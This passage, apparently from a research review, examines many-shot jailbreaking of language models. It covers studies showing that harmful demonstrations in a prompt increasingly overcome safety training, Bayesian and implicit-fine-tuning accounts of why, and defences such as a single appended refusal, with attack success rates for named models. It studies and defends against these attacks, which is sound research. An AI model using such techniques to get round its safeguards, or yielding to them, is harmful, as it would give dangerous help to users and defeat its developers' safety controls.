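Two commercial models judged the replies. On the insult task, they rated 2 per cent of replies inappropriate with no demonstrations, 42 per cent with 4, and 96 to 97 per cent with 48. On three sets of harmful requests, the rate was 3 to 7 per cent with 4 demonstrations and 21 to 46 per cent with the longest prompts. As with Claude 2.0, eliciting insults took far fewer demonstrations than eliciting harmful instructions.

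Anil and colleagues reported in 2024 that formatting changes the intercept but not the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery reported that replacing the official role labels with invented ones flattened the slope, but their figures show that this depended on the task. On insults, the only task on which Anil and colleagues had tested formatting, the slope was −0.013 with either kind of label. The slope did change on the three sets of harmful requests, where the invented labels also removed almost all inappropriate replies. These results come from one model. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model of this size has trouble parsing unfamiliar labels, in which case larger models would be less affected.

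Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The success rate typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length. Demonstrations on a mixture of topics had no consistent advantage over demonstrations on one topic, which contradicts the 2024 finding on diversity.

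Several differences in method could account for this. Each of these prompts opened with an instruction that encouraged harmful answers, which may partly explain the early peak. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the final rise. The team also took its demonstrations from public datasets, and suggested that the freshly generated ones in the 2024 study might have worked better because they were new to the model. It measured success on 50 questions and did not fit a law to log-likelihoods, so its results do not refute the power law, but they do show that a regular curve in log-likelihood does not guarantee a regular rise in success rate.

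More recent models differ sharply in how much harmful demonstrations increase their compliance. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four open models with up to 128 demonstrations, ending each prompt with one of 1,404 harmful requests. Compliance generally rose in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B as harmful examples made up more of the prompt, but stayed low in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained the model specifically against long runs of harmful demonstrations. Whatever the reason, a model can learn from examples without being susceptible to this method.

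Many of the 2024 study's findings still rest on its original experiments. The link between model size and slope comes from unreleased versions of Claude. Kim and colleagues found that larger Llama 3.1 models were more vulnerable to some long prompts, but they measured success rates, which can't be used to determine the slope. Arora and colleagues report that their own law predicted many-shot jailbreaking well in real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. This supports the general regularity on newer systems, but it doesn't test how formatting or topic affects it. Most direct tests on newer systems used open-weight models. Kim's team could also test Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model, because users can turn off its safety filters, but they measured its success rate rather than log-likelihoods. To repeat the original measurement on a current commercial system, researchers would need the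 developer to reveal the probabilities the model assigns to a given text. Google's models were left out of the 2024 comparison because that information wasn't available.

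## The view that examples are evidence about how to behave

Anil and colleagues found that harmful answers become steadily more likely as a prompt includes more demonstrations of unsafe answers, and that ordinary safety training mostly changes where that curve starts and leaves its slope unchanged. We would expect both results if safety training made unsafe behaviour unlikely without removing the model's ability to produce it. Each demonstration would then be evidence that unsafe behaviour belongs in the conversation, and enough demonstrations would outweigh the training. This is called the Bayesian account, after Bayes' rule for revising probabilities given evidence.

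### Many ways of behaving in one model

A base model learns from text by many kinds of writer, from textbook authors to people insulting each other online. The next word depends on the kind of text, so pre-training rewards the model for inferring that kind from the words so far. The trained model can therefore continue a text in many different ways, and the prompt determines which one dominates.

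*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks, following an earlier proposal by Xie and colleagues about in-context learning in general. Let w be one way of behaving. After N demonstrations, its probability is proportional to

P(w) × P(answer 1 | question 1, w) × … × P(answer N | question N, w)

The first factor, P(w), is the prior probability of w, before the model has read any demonstrations. Each of the other factors is a likelihood, which measures how well one demonstration fits w. The model's reply is an average of the replies that each w would produce, weighted by these probabilities.

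Suppose an unsafe behaviour has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and each harmful demonstration is three times as probable under it as under the safe alternative. Six demonstrations multiply the odds of the unsafe behaviour by 729, raising its probability to 42 per cent, and a seventh raises it to 69 per cent. If safety training had made the prior ten times smaller, the probability would pass 50 per cent at the ninth demonstration instead of the seventh.

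Independent evidence suggests that models contain a range of characters before safety training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role, they averaged the residual stream over the model's answers. The main dimension along which these averages varied was almost the same in all three models, with fantastical characters at one end and roles close to the model's normal behaviour as an assistant, such as evaluator and reviewer, at the other. When the team repeated the analysis on the base version of one model, the main dimensions of variation were nearly identical.

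Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the model's normal behaviour minus the average for all the roles. Adding this direction to the residual stream of base models, which nobody had trained to be assistants, made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. Developers evidently build the assistant on helpful human characters that the base model already has. This supports the first part of the Bayesian account, that a model holds many ways of behaving, but does not show that the model chooses between them by weighing evidence.

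### From evidence to a crossover point

The simple calculation above predicts that models learn faster than they do. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this and gives a formula that predicts how many demonstrations it takes to change a model's behaviour. In the paper, a model's "belief" in a way of behaving means only the probability that it behaves that way.

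Their formula considers two possibilities, a target behaviour c, such as answering as a psychopath would, and everything else, c′. Taking natural logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum:

log odds of c = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(demonstrations | c) / P(demonstrations | c′)]

The first term is the prior and the second is the evidence. To estimate the evidence, the team borrowed an assumption from research on how people learn rules, that each example that conflicts with a rule lowers its log-likelihood by the same amount. If all N demonstrations show behaviour c, none conflicts with c and all conflict with c′, so the evidence for c would grow in proportion to N.

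Models learn more slowly than this, so Bigelow and colleagues used the power law to discount later examples. Suppose the nth demonstration contributes A × n^(−α), where α is the exponent that the power law above called a. Adding up the contributions of N demonstrations gives approximately

evidence = A × N^(1−α) / (1 − α) = g × N^(1−α)

where g stands for A / (1 − α). If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, and it takes four times as many demonstrations to get twice the evidence.

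The formula also covers steering, in which researchers add a multiple m of some direction to the residual stream, as they do to strengthen or weaken refusal. If the model represents c along that direction, steering changes the log odds by a fixed amount, a × m, whatever the prompt contains. A shift that does not depend on the prompt has the same effect as a different prior. Writing b for the original log prior odds, the full model is

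log odds = a × m + b + g × N^(1−α)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

The two behaviours are equally likely when the log odds are zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (−(a × m + b) / g)^(1/(1−α))

An intermediate equation in the paper has the opposite signs, but it conflicts with the final model and with the formula for N*.

For example, if a model has no steering (m = 0), g is 1 and α is 0.5, the log odds are b plus the square root of N. The crossover then comes at 36 demonstrations if b is −6 and at 64 if b is −8. The table gives the probability of the target behaviour, in per cent.

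| Demonstrations | b = −6 | b = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 36 | 50 | 12 |
| 64 | 88 | 50 |
| 100 | 98 | 88 |

Lowering b from −6 to −8 makes the behaviour about seven times less likely when there are no demonstrations, but 28 more demonstrations make up the difference. Safety training that only lowers the prior therefore postpones the change in behaviour. Steering with a × m equal to 2 would also offset the lower b, bringing the second model's crossover back to 36. Changing how much the model learns from each demonstration has a larger effect. With b at −6, halving g raises the crossover from 36 to 144, and raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 raises it to 1,296.

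### Testing the formula

Bigelow's team tested the formula on yes-or-no persona questions like those Anil and colleagues used, which ask whether the model would make a given statement. The five sets of questions covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that fits the persona is "no" for half of the questions in each set, so a model that had only learned to say "yes" would match the persona half the time.

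The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 25 different numbers of demonstrations, from 0 to 128, and a range of steering strengths, averaging over 100 random selections of demonstrations for each number. They fitted a, b, g and α to 725 averages for each set of questions. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. Predicted and measured crossover points had a correlation of 0.97.

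The results were similar for other models. For Qwen-2.5-7B the two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91, and for Gemma-2-9B both were 0.97. For Llama-3.1-70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters as the main model, the correlation for the probabilities was 0.98, and the model adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations. The formula also worked on a harmless task in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas that models accept readily from the start.

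These are good results for a formula with four fitted numbers. The crossover points are a more demanding test than the 725 averages, because many of the averages lie on a plateau near 100 per cent, where almost any rising curve would fit. The team held out steering strengths, not prompt lengths, so the test does not show whether measurements at up to 100 demonstrations can predict what happens at 1,000.

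The formula also does not match the power law it is based on. In the worked example with b at −6, the negative log-likelihood of the target answer is 0.69 at 36 demonstrations and about 0.002 at 144. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, it would only halve, to 0.35. Averaging over many questions whose answers change at different numbers of demonstrations can produce a slower decline, so the formula and the power law may be compatible. Still, the discount was added to make the evidence accumulate at a realistic rate, and Bayes' rule does not require it.

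### Training a behaviour away and bringing it back

If safety training only lowers a prior, we should be able to train a behaviour away and then recover it with demonstrations. Arora and colleagues tested this with their Bayesian scaling law. With two ways of behaving, the law gives the probability of the next example as

[ρ₁ P₁^(kn+1) + ρ₂ P₂^(kn+1)] / [ρ₁ P₁^(kn) + ρ₂ P₂^(kn)]

Here n is the number of demonstrations, ρ₁ is the prior of the behaviour they show, and P₁ is the probability that this behaviour gives to one such example. ρ₂ and P₂ are the same quantities for the alternative, and k measures how much the model learns per demonstration. If ρ₁ is 0.01, P₁ is 0.8, P₂ is 0.1 and k is 1, the probability starts at 11 per cent, rises to 15, 37 and 69 per cent after one, two and three demonstrations, and levels off at 80 per cent, the value of P₁. The law separates how readily a model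 adopts a behaviour (ρ₁) from how well it can carry out that behaviour (P₁).

Arora's team trained small transformers on sequences from five artificial sources, fine-tuned them on only one source, and then prompted them with examples from the other four. Small amounts of fine-tuning moved the prior sharply toward the favoured source but had little effect on what the models had learned about the others. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the examples stopped working. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed what the models had learned about every source, including the favoured one, and all the scaling laws fitted worse as this training went on. Whether training changes only the prior seems to depend on the method and the amount of training.

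The team also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of persona questions and on harmful requests from HarmBench. The fitted prior for unsafe behaviour was lower in the instruction-tuned version, but with enough demonstrations the probability of that behaviour still rose to its maximum. This directly supports the account, though the evidence comes from only one pair of models. GPT-OSS-20B, which Dai and Patel found resistant to harmful demonstrations, is harder to explain this way. Either its prior is so low that 128 demonstrations cannot overcome it, or its training changed how much it learns from them.

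Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, extended the idea to models that accept images as well as text. They assume that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode. Each harmful demonstration adds to the log odds of the harmful mode, and each benign one, in which the assistant responds safely, subtracts from them. To look for these modes in one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, they recorded its internal states under different contexts and fitted statistical models with one to four clusters. Two clusters gave the best balance between fit and complexity. This is consistent with the theory, but contexts that differ mainly in how many harmful examples they contain might produce two clusters for other reasons.

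The team then fitted an S-shaped curve to part of its data and used the curve to predict success rates in the rest, with a root-mean-square error of 3.5 percentage points. Success rates rose with the number of harmful demonstrations in all seven models, including two commercial ones. For text prompts, going from no demonstrations to 12 raised the rate from 11 to 47 per cent in GPT-5.4 and from 19 to 51 per cent in Gemini 3.5 Flash.

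In Zhang and colleagues' data for Qwen3-VL-8B with text prompts, the first four demonstrations raised the log odds of success by about 1.0, the next four by 0.4 and the last four by 0.35. If the evidence simply added up, these steps would be equal, so the discount in Bigelow's formula seems necessary here too. Benign demonstrations also count for less than harmful ones. With two harmful and six benign examples, the success rate was 26 per cent, slightly above the 21 per cent without examples. In a plain sum, a benign demonstration would therefore be worth at most a third of a harmful one.

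The study adds evidence that a similar pattern appears in models from 2025 and 2026 and in answers that the models write themselves. However, its experiments do not cleanly test ordinary readable context, because the researchers also altered both the demonstrations and the final request with adversarial optimisation. The rates with no demonstrations, which are already above 10 per cent, include the effect of that alteration.

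### What a good fit leaves open

Like the yes-or-no results in the 2024 study, Bigelow's persona results are weak evidence about whether a model would write out harmful instructions. Supporters of the account can reply that the same pattern appears in other kinds of test. Arora's team included harmful requests, but measured the probability of answers written in advance. Zhang's team had a judge assess answers the model wrote freely, but the prompts were altered. None of these studies fits Bigelow's crossover formula to plain-text harmful requests that a model answers in its own words. The persona results are best read as a precise test of the theory on the kind of behaviour that is easiest to measure.

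A Bayesian formula can also fit a system that does nothing Bayesian, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. On seven real models, their Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for the logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. They conclude only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how models behave.

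Bigelow's steering experiments provide further evidence by changing something inside the model and finding the effect that the theory predicts. Steering toward a persona has to favour "yes" on some questions and "no" on others, so it cannot work by simply raising the score of one word. It must act before the model turns the persona into an answer. This weakens the objection that the effect follows from the architecture. The model converts scores into probabilities with a softmax, so anything that adds a constant to the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" also adds a constant to the log odds, whether or not the model is weighing evidence.

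It is still unclear how the demonstrations change the persona. Steering usually worked in only one layer or a few, and the researchers do not know which components compute the evidence or whether they come before or after those layers. One side experiment casts doubt on the idea that demonstrations and steering push the model along the same direction. When the researchers recomputed the steering direction with demonstrations already in the prompt, its similarity to the original direction dropped suddenly after a single example. The new directions also had a weaker effect than the original at equal strength, and the researchers could not explain why. Steering also stopped following the formula at high strengths, where answers drifted toward 50 per cent, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini.

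The Bayesian account therefore mainly describes what the model computes. Attention heads have to carry information from the demonstrations to the answer in any case, so an explanation in terms of heads can be compatible with it. The two conflict only if the explanation in terms of heads predicts something the Bayesian account does not, such as a strong effect from text that gives no evidence for unsafe behaviour.

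### The martingale test

A more basic objection is that language models break rules that any Bayesian learner must follow. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one such rule, the martingale property, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* It applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of the same coin.

Suppose a Bayesian learner begins with no view about a coin's bias, and then sees seven heads in ten tosses. Its probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or two thirds. Now let it imagine the next toss before predicting the one after. With probability two thirds it imagines heads, and its prediction rises to 9/13. With probability one third it imagines tails, and its prediction falls to 8/13. The average is

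2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3

The prediction is unchanged on average, as it should be, because imagining data provides no new information. In symbols, the property requires that

P(example n+1 = z | first n examples) = P(example n+k = z | first n examples)

for every value z and every k.

Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on artificial data with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models generated short runs of imagined examples, their predictions stayed the same on average, as Bayesian learning requires. Over longer runs, their predictions drifted in certain settings, so the models changed their answers based on data they had made up. Their uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

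Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact test and ask how much error this failure adds. They showed mathematically that the average error from reading examples in one order equals the error that would remain after averaging predictions over all allowed orders, plus a non-negative extra error from using a single order. The difference from ideal Bayesian prediction can therefore be measured.

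In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal predictions was small, between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction after 256 examples of sequences built from two or four symbols. Because simply predicting the frequencies seen so far might work as well, Chlon and colleagues compared the models with both methods. The models were closer to the Bayesian predictions, especially when they had seen few examples. With many examples the two methods give nearly the same predictions, so the comparison cannot tell them apart.

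Together, the two studies show that in-context learning is not exactly Bayesian but may be close to it, at least on simple sequences. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives theoretical support for describing models as approximately Bayesian. It divides the error of in-context learning into the gap between the trained model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has, which shrinks as the context grows. We cannot tell from this division how large the gap is in a particular chat model. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a way to stabilise a model so that its predictions satisfy the martingale property, which implies that ordinary models do not satisfy it without correction.

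These results concern coin-like data, and refusing or complying is a different sort of behaviour. They still help to interpret Bigelow's fit, because the team averaged over 100 random selections of demonstrations at each length, which would hide any effect of order. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than individual results. It is a reasonable guide to how a model responds to 50 demonstrations on average, but is less reliable for a particular 50 in a particular order.

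### Whether evidence accumulates over a conversation

Under the Bayesian account, it should matter little whether the evidence arrives in one long prompt or over many turns. Zhang and colleagues tested this by spreading the same demonstrations over several turns of a conversation with Qwen3-VL-8B. The success rate again rose with the number of demonstrations, but with eight demonstrations it was 4 to 6 percentage points lower than in a single prompt, so placement seems to have some effect.

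The strongest evidence against steady accumulation comes from the study of the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, and measured where each reply fell on the axis. Coding and writing conversations kept the tested models close to their normal behaviour. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI made them drift away from it, even though no one was trying to jailbreak them.

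To find out what caused the drift, the researchers turned 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the position of the model's next reply. The latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

In the Bayesian formula, each new piece of text adds to the log odds left by the text before it. The latest message should therefore predict the change in a model's position, while the position itself should depend on the whole history. Lu's team concluded instead that the position depends most strongly on the latest message and much less on the previous position.

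The finding is less damaging than it first appears because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, a user's message late in a conversation reflects what came before it. Someone who has described their grief for ten turns will probably send an eleventh message about grief, and that message alone would then predict the position well. If most conversations settle into a position early, later changes will be small and largely random, so nothing would predict them. To separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation, researchers would have to send the same final message after different conversations.

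Another of Lu's experiments comes close to doing that. The researchers began 2,750 conversations by giving the model one of 275 roles and an unrelated question. In the second turn they asked one of 440 harmful questions, using the same 440 after every opening. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The opening therefore affected the answer to a question that did not depend on it. But two turns are too few to show accumulation, and the role instruction may still have influenced the model directly.

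The same experiment is a problem for theories with only two modes. When the researchers told the model to be an angel or a demon, both roles moved it about the same distance from its normal behaviour, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that leaving the assistant role makes harmful characters possible but not certain. A Bayesian model can account for this by giving each character its own prior, but that takes many more parameters than the four in Bigelow's formula. Bigelow's team lists the restriction to two possibilities as a limitation.

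Lu's team also tried to stop the drift directly by setting a minimum for how strongly the residual stream points toward the assistant end of the axis and raising any value that fell below it. In Bayesian terms, a lower prior only delays the crossover, whereas a floor limits how far any amount of context can move the model away from the assistant end. Applied to several layers at once in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the method cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Those jailbreaks told the model to adopt a harmful character, so the result does not show whether the floor would work against hundreds of demonstrations.

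## The view that examples act like temporary fine-tuning

The Bayesian account describes how a model's behaviour changes as demonstrations accumulate, but not the process inside the model that causes the change. Some researchers think this process resembles fine-tuning, and call it implicit fine-tuning. On this view, 100 examples of compliance in a prompt affect a model much as training on them would, except that the effect ends with the conversation. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo safety training in six small updates, so the view could explain many-shot jailbreaking.

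### An attention layer that performs a training step

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which computes the gradient of the loss and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the model's error on the training examples.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that attention can do the same thing in a simple case. Their task was linear regression, in which a learner looks for a matrix W such that Wx is close to y for N example pairs of x and y. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, changes W by

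ΔW = −(η/N) × sum over i of (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The bracket is the error on example i. Suppose x and y are single numbers, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), W starts at 0 and η is 0.2. Then ΔW is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the learner now predicts 3 for a new input of 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

An attention head can compute the same prediction without changing the model's weights. It uses the example inputs as keys, the outputs as values and the new input as the query. The attention weights are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The weighted sum of the outputs is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and scaling by η/N gives 3.

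This works only if the head uses the products directly, but a real head passes them through a softmax. Von Oswald's team removed the softmax, which leaves linear attention, and proved that a single layer with suitable weights performs exactly one step of gradient descent. When they trained such layers on regression tasks, the learned weights matched the weights from their proof. They expected the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

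Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a bolder claim about real language models. If we ignore the softmax, a head's output for a query q is

(W₀ + ΔW) q, where ΔW = sum over demonstration tokens i of vᵢ kᵢᵀ

W₀ is the effect of the rest of the prompt, and v and k are the values and keys. Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds up products of two vectors, an error signal and an input, so the demonstrations act on the head like a weight update.

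Dai and colleagues tested the analogy on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six classification tasks. They either put up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples. On average, in-context learning corrected 86 per cent of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89 per cent in the larger one. The two methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.186 and 0.225, compared with about zero for random changes.

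### An exact result that proves less than it seems to

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, removed the need to ignore the softmax. Let A(x) be the output of the attention layer at a token x without the context C, let A(C, x) be its output with the context, and let W be the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows. In a simplified transformer layer, the context has the same effect as changing W by

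ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W (A(C, x) − A(x)), which is the difference the context made. An MLP with the changed weights therefore gives the same output without the context as the original MLP gives with it. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every token position, later layers and layers with normalisation.

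However, the theorem holds for any prompt, including one with no examples, and for any weights, including those of an untrained model. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. The theorem therefore guarantees that some weight change would reproduce the effect of 100 harmful demonstrations, but not that this change resembles training on them.

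The implicit weight change also depends on the token the model is processing, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every later token, so the analogy is only approximate even in theory. The direct evidence for a resemblance comes from small transformers trained on linear regression, where the implicit updates reduced the error at a similar rate to real fine-tuning updates and had similar directions.

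### The drift experiment

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to jailbreaks in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the final token of the prompt.

To see where these states lay, the team first recorded the states for a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts without demonstrations. They then reduced the states to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Harmful and benign prompts formed separate regions. With one demonstration, the harmful request lay in the harmful region. As the number of demonstrations rose, it moved steadily towards the benign region in both models, and with 16 it was entirely on the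 benign side.

Chen and colleagues explain the drift with a formula for the change in the activation Z at the harmful request x:

change in Z(x) ≈ −(η/N) × sum over i of ∇Z(x) ∇L(example i)

∇L(example i) is the gradient of the loss on the ith demonstration. The minus sign reverses it, so the implied weight change makes that demonstration's harmful answer more likely. ∇Z(x) converts a change in weights into a change in the activation at the request. The factor η sets the size of the implicit training step, and dividing by N, the number of demonstrations, averages over them. The formula is first-order, so it leaves out effects that depend on the square of the step size and is therefore accurate only for small steps.

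### What the formula does not explain

The derivation defines the new activation as the one the model would have after a gradient step on the harmful examples, then uses a standard approximation to estimate it. This estimates how a little harmful fine-tuning would change the activation, but it does not show that reading the examples has the same effect. Dherin's theorem cannot show this either, for the reasons above. The obvious test would be to fine-tune the two models on the same demonstrations and see whether the request's activation moves in the same direction as it does when the models read them in context, but Chen's team report no such comparison.

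As written, the formula also fails to predict the drift it is meant to explain. If each demonstration contributes a movement of 0.1 toward the benign region, the average is 0.1 whether there is one demonstration or 16. More examples could make the average less noisy, but not larger. A sum would grow from 0.1 to 1.6, and the team's separate formula for explicit harmful fine-tuning does use a sum. Using a sum here, or a learning rate that rises with N, would fix the problem, but the derivation doesn't justify either change.

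The map shows movement but gives little evidence of its cause. A Bayesian account predicts the same drift, because more evidence for unsafe behaviour should change the state that leads to a refusal. The drift would also be expected if a long prompt simply weakened the request's influence on the final token. It would help to test the same number of harmless demonstrations, and the same harmful questions followed by refusals, but the study reports neither control. The study also fitted the map to isolated prompts, so it may distort the position of much longer prompts with many exchanges.

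The experiments also do not connect the size of the drift to the success of the attack. The team measured drift with up to 16 demonstrations, but measured the effect of length on success with 32 to 256. The attack success rate on Llama peaked at 64 demonstrations, whereas we would expect a steadily accumulating update to make it keep rising or level off.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

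If harmful examples act like harmful training, a safe example should act like training in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues built a defence called SafeEnd on this idea. It adds one demonstration after the user's request, a question about getting round security checks followed by a short refusal. The demonstration is the same for every prompt and model, and the method doesn't need access to the model's weights.

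The team tested it against many-shot jailbreaking and three other attacks. PANDAS is a strengthened form of many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo escalates a conversation gradually, and X-teaming uses other models to adapt the conversation as it proceeds. The table gives the percentage attack success rate on HarmBench requests before and after adding the refusal.

| Model | Many-shot | PANDAS | Crescendo | X-teaming |
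|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 4.2 | 68.0 → 4.5 | 77.0 → 0.0 | 60.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 → 3.5 | 44.0 → 3.8 | 48.8 → 0.0 | 42.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 → 4.5 | 10.5 → 4.7 | 46.0 → 0.0 | 89.3 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 → 4.2 | 10.8 → 4.5 | 57.0 → 0.0 | 36.4 → 0.0 |

On AdvBench, a second set of requests, the rates with the defence were again between 0 and 4.9 per cent. The paper labels all these results as coming from 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere it reports the 63.5 per cent for Llama at 64 demonstrations and a rise in Qwen's rate from 22.0 to 39.5 per cent as prompts lengthened. Some of the starting rates therefore probably come from longer prompts.

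The defence reduced the models' usefulness only slightly. Across seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, conversation and long documents, no model lost more than 0.7 points on any test. Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent on one test of excessive caution and from 8.0 to 8.4 per cent on another. Qwen's rose from 19.3 to 19.7 per cent and from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent on the same tests.

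These are large effects for one short example, though a classifier judged the answers and the team did not test attackers who knew about the defence. The results do not necessarily support the theory. Chen's team write the total change at the harmful request as the sum of a harmful shift from the demonstrations and a safe shift from the refusal. But the refusal comes after the request, and attention only carries information forward, so the refusal cannot alter activations at the request in any layer. It must act at later tokens, namely those of the added example, the chat template and the answer. The team did not measure the model's internal state with the defence in place.

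The paper's own test of where to place the refusal makes the difficulty worse. With the refusal at the start of the prompt, the attack success rate on Llama was 58.0 per cent, only slightly below the 63.5 per cent with no defence. It was 42.5 per cent with the refusal in the middle of the demonstrations and 4.2 per cent with the refusal after the request. The refusal can change the activation at the request only if it comes before the request, and in those positions it helped much less. The formula also predicts the same total wherever the refusal is placed, because the order of terms does not affect a sum.

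Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because it produces an unusually strong gradient. They attribute this to safety training, which has taught the model to map a wide range of harmful requests to a narrow region of refusals. The strong gradient might explain why a single example can be enough, but it would not explain any effect of the example's position, because the gradient would be just as strong at the start of the prompt. Another defence they tested, which inserts ten safety examples, reduced the rate only to 55.0 per cent.

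A simpler explanation is that the model gives extra weight to the latest exchange and continues it. A recent refusal of a harmful request probably makes the model refuse another harmful request. The model can't be copying the refusal indiscriminately, because it still answers harmless requests when the same example follows them. At the end of the prompt, it would therefore need to use information from both the example and the request.

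### The dispute over real models

Researchers disputed the analogy with gradient descent before anyone applied it to jailbreaks. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined Dai's evidence on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and showed that the original similarity score could be misleading, because the way it scales vectors can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. Without this scaling, the average similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

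A more serious problem for this view is that untrained models, which cannot learn from examples, scored about as high. On one set of film reviews, the trained model scored 0.05 and the untrained one 0.09. When the team compared changes in attention weights instead, the trained model did better on three of five tasks, so the evidence is mixed.

Deutch and colleagues also found that when a model reads examples, the change in one layer depends only on earlier layers, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the gradient for a layer depends on later layers too. A modified form of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own prediction matched in-context learning better, raising the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167. The scores remained low, and the team concluded that a weaker correspondence might still hold.

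Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples, and compared the ten most likely tokens from each version. The two versions agreed less with each other than in-context learning agreed with itself when the examples were reordered. With few examples, in-context learning also usually did better than fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified 42 per cent of news articles correctly, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69 per cent.

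The effect of order is a stronger objection. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, whereas reordering the examples in a prompt changes a model's predictions. Even variants of gradient descent that process examples one after another were less sensitive to order than in-context learning. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the task from the examples and apply what it already knows, which is close to the Bayesian account. Chen's team cite this paper, among others, in support of their analogy, although Shen and colleagues argue against it.

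Supporters can partly reply that Shen's team, as it acknowledges, tested the strongest version of the claim and could not check every subset of weights that a model might implicitly update. Dherin's version also allows the order of examples to matter and does not depend on linear attention, but it is more general because it specifies less about what the update does. Shen and colleagues also point out that the weights in von Oswald's original construction contain the factor η/N, where N is the number of examples, so the weights would have to change with N, and with no examples the factor is infinite. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, a 2025 paper that builds a similar linear layer, warns that practical transformers violate its assumptions and that it does not explain how they learn from prompts.

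### Separating fine-tuning from evidence

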